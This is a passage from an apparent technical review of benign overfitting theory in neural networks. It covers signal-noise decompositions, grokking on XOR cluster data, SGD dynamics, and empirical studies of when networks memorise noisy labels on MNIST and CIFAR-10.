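Above $v_*$, the second layer changes little relative to the filters, and the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting matches the one Kou and colleagues found, up to logarithmic factors. Below $v_*$, the filters first grow until they reach a certain ratio to the second-layer weights, and then both layers grow together at that ratio. The network generalises only if $\|\mu\|_2^2/\sigma_p$ is at least about $1/(mv_0^2)$, so halving $v_0$ doubles the minimum length of the signal vector.

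Fixing the second layer is thus a harmless simplification only if its weights start large enough. Shang and colleagues still require $d$ to exceed $n^2$ by logarithmic factors and the filters to start with small weights.

Deeper networks are harder to analyse because the second layer of filters takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, and these change during training. The second layer's weights therefore have no fixed set of vectors along which to move, a difficulty that also arose with the queries and keys of a transformer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, avoid it by keeping the weights close to their initial values. For ReLU networks of any depth, they bound the test error by the share of flipped labels plus a term that falls exponentially with $n^2$. This term is smaller if the network's output changes slowly with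 its input.

The main assumption is that the tangent kernel is larger, on average, for two examples of the same class than for two of different classes. Zhu and colleagues computed these averages for the MNIST digits and found that this usually holds. The assumption requires the features at initialisation to distinguish the classes already, so the theorem applies to deep networks but does not cover feature learning.

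The assumption of a small initialisation is also difficult to drop, because larger initial weights tend to make training lazy. Kou and colleagues assume that a filter's initial response to a noise vector is below about $\sqrt{n/d}$. Karhadkar and colleagues only assume that the weights are small enough to keep the network's initial output below a constant, whatever the dimension. This is enough because their proof bounds the total length of the weights instead of following each filter. Small initial weights seem less important in simulations than in the proofs. Xu and Chen, for example, used PyTorch's default initialisation, as did the experiments on sharpness-aware minimisation.

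### Signals that one direction cannot carry

Another restriction is that a linear classifier could separate the classes in most of these data. It cannot do so in XOR data, because the positive examples cluster around $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ and the negative ones around $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied a two-layer ReLU network on such data with a small constant fraction of the labels flipped. After one step of gradient descent, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but its test error is close to 50%. Later in training, it still fits every label, but its test error is close to zero. Such a delay between fitting and generalising is called grokking.

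At the start all loss derivatives are nearly equal, and after one step the network is approximately a linear classifier. In high dimension the network can fit each example through that example's own noise. The signals of opposite clusters mostly cancel, since $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have the same label. But by chance a filter initially responds to slightly more examples from one cluster than from its opposite, often by close to $\sqrt n$. Further steps amplify this imbalance until the filters align with the four cluster centres.

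Xu and colleagues count which examples activate each filter instead of assigning a coefficient to each example. The counts suit data in which the signal first has to emerge from a random imbalance, but the analysis needs a very large input dimension $d$. The conditions $\|\mu\|_2^2\ge Cn^{0.51}\sqrt d$ and $d\ge Cn^2\|\mu\|_2^2$ together require $d$ to be of order $n^5$ or more, which is ten billion for $n=100$ examples. The guarantee also ends after $\sqrt n$ steps, because the proof needs the loss derivatives to be almost equal, whereas Kou and colleagues only need them to be within a constant factor of each other.

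Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, allow a more general signal. The label is a function of the input's components in a few fixed directions, which span the "teacher subspace". They split each filter into a part inside this subspace and a perpendicular part, the complement, and train both layers. Each step uses one new example, and the number of filters and the number of steps are both proportional to the input dimension, so no $n^2$ condition arises. Because no example repeats, the analysis has no memorisation or noise coefficient to track.

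The filters' complements start out random but develop a common structure over many steps, even though they have no influence on the label. Each new example moves all the complements along one shared random direction, by amounts that partly depend on the label and are therefore correlated between filters. In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of their inner products reached about 63, while the initial eigenvalues lay below about 4. Errors that many filters share do not average out, so the test error rises.

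In further simulations with ReLU, freezing the weights along directions outside the signal directions improved generalisation, although the theory covers only smooth, bounded activations. In the signal-noise proofs, poor generalisation comes from memorising training examples. Demir and Doğan's result shows that movement outside the signal directions can harm generalisation even when each example is used only once. Like the signal-noise decomposition, their split requires knowing the signal directions.

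### What trained networks show

The standard image datasets are far outside the range of the proofs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, and the $n^2$ condition would allow 55 images. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 numbers, and the condition would allow 28. The milder estimate $\sqrt{n/d}$ is also above 1, at about 4 for CIFAR-10 and 9 for MNIST.

We can still check the update rules against the order in which real networks fit correct and wrong labels. On an example with a flipped label, the signal patch moves the prediction towards the true label, and the example's own noise moves it towards the assigned label. In the ReLU network, the early growth rates give a ratio of signal effect to noise effect of about $(1-2p)\,n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. If this ratio is well above 1, the network at first predicts the true label of a mislabelled example and memorises the wrong one later.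 If it is below 1, the network fits wrong labels about as early as correct ones.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this order on MNIST. They trained a perceptron, a fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, after replacing a share of the labels with random wrong ones. The table gives averages over ten runs, with test accuracy measured against the true labels:

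| Wrong training labels | Mislabelled images classified by true label after 5 epochs | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

After five epochs the network predicted the assigned wrong label for at most 3% of the mislabelled images. It had memorised 10% of the wrong labels by epochs 10 to 12, 50% by epochs 18 to 23, and 96% to 98% by the end. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began.

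In the two-patch model, this order corresponds to a large $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The best-known theorem about wrong labels, by Kou and colleagues, covers only small values, so it does not apply to the regime in which this network seems to start.

The final test errors do not fit the theory's two outcomes well either. They are about 15%, 34%, 57% and 80%, each close to the share of wrong labels. A classifier that copied the label of the most similar training image would make about as many errors. This kind of overfitting, between near-optimal prediction and guessing, is called tempered overfitting. It is plausible when there are many more images than dimensions, because the noise memorised from one training image then overlaps with the noise in many new images.

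Another result is consistent with the signal part of the update rules, in which correct labels strengthen the signal and wrong ones weaken it. With ten classes and random wrong labels, the true label remains the most common one in each class until 90% of the labels are wrong. The network still learned the digits when 80% were wrong. When every label was wrong, its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. But any method that learns the typical label of similar images would behave similarly.

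Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, found the same order when they trained perceptrons with three, five and seven layers on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest network fitted only correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs, then began to fit the wrong labels while its test loss rose. After about 7,000 epochs the test loss fell again, although the network continued to fit the wrong labels. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the training set, including the wrong labels, about as well, but their test loss did not recover.

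Kubo and colleagues also compared the average activations of correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. These averages moved apart as the networks learned the wrong labels, most strongly in the layers near the output. Test images that a network classified correctly produced activations close to those of correctly labelled training images. This resembles storing exceptions separately from the general pattern, but the separation was about as strong in the five-layer network, which did not recover. Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but their evidence is a falling test loss, which is weaker evidence than a test error close to the best possible one.

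All of this evidence about the decomposition is indirect. Nobody knows the true signal vector of a photograph, so neither study could measure signal and noise coefficients. Both measured which labels the networks fitted and when, but any learner that finds common patterns before isolated exceptions would also fit correct labels first. Both studies also trained mainly with Adam, which moves weights outside the span that the decomposition describes. The experiment of Han and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. They attached known random noise to images of digits, so one can measure how strongly a trained filter responds to that noise.
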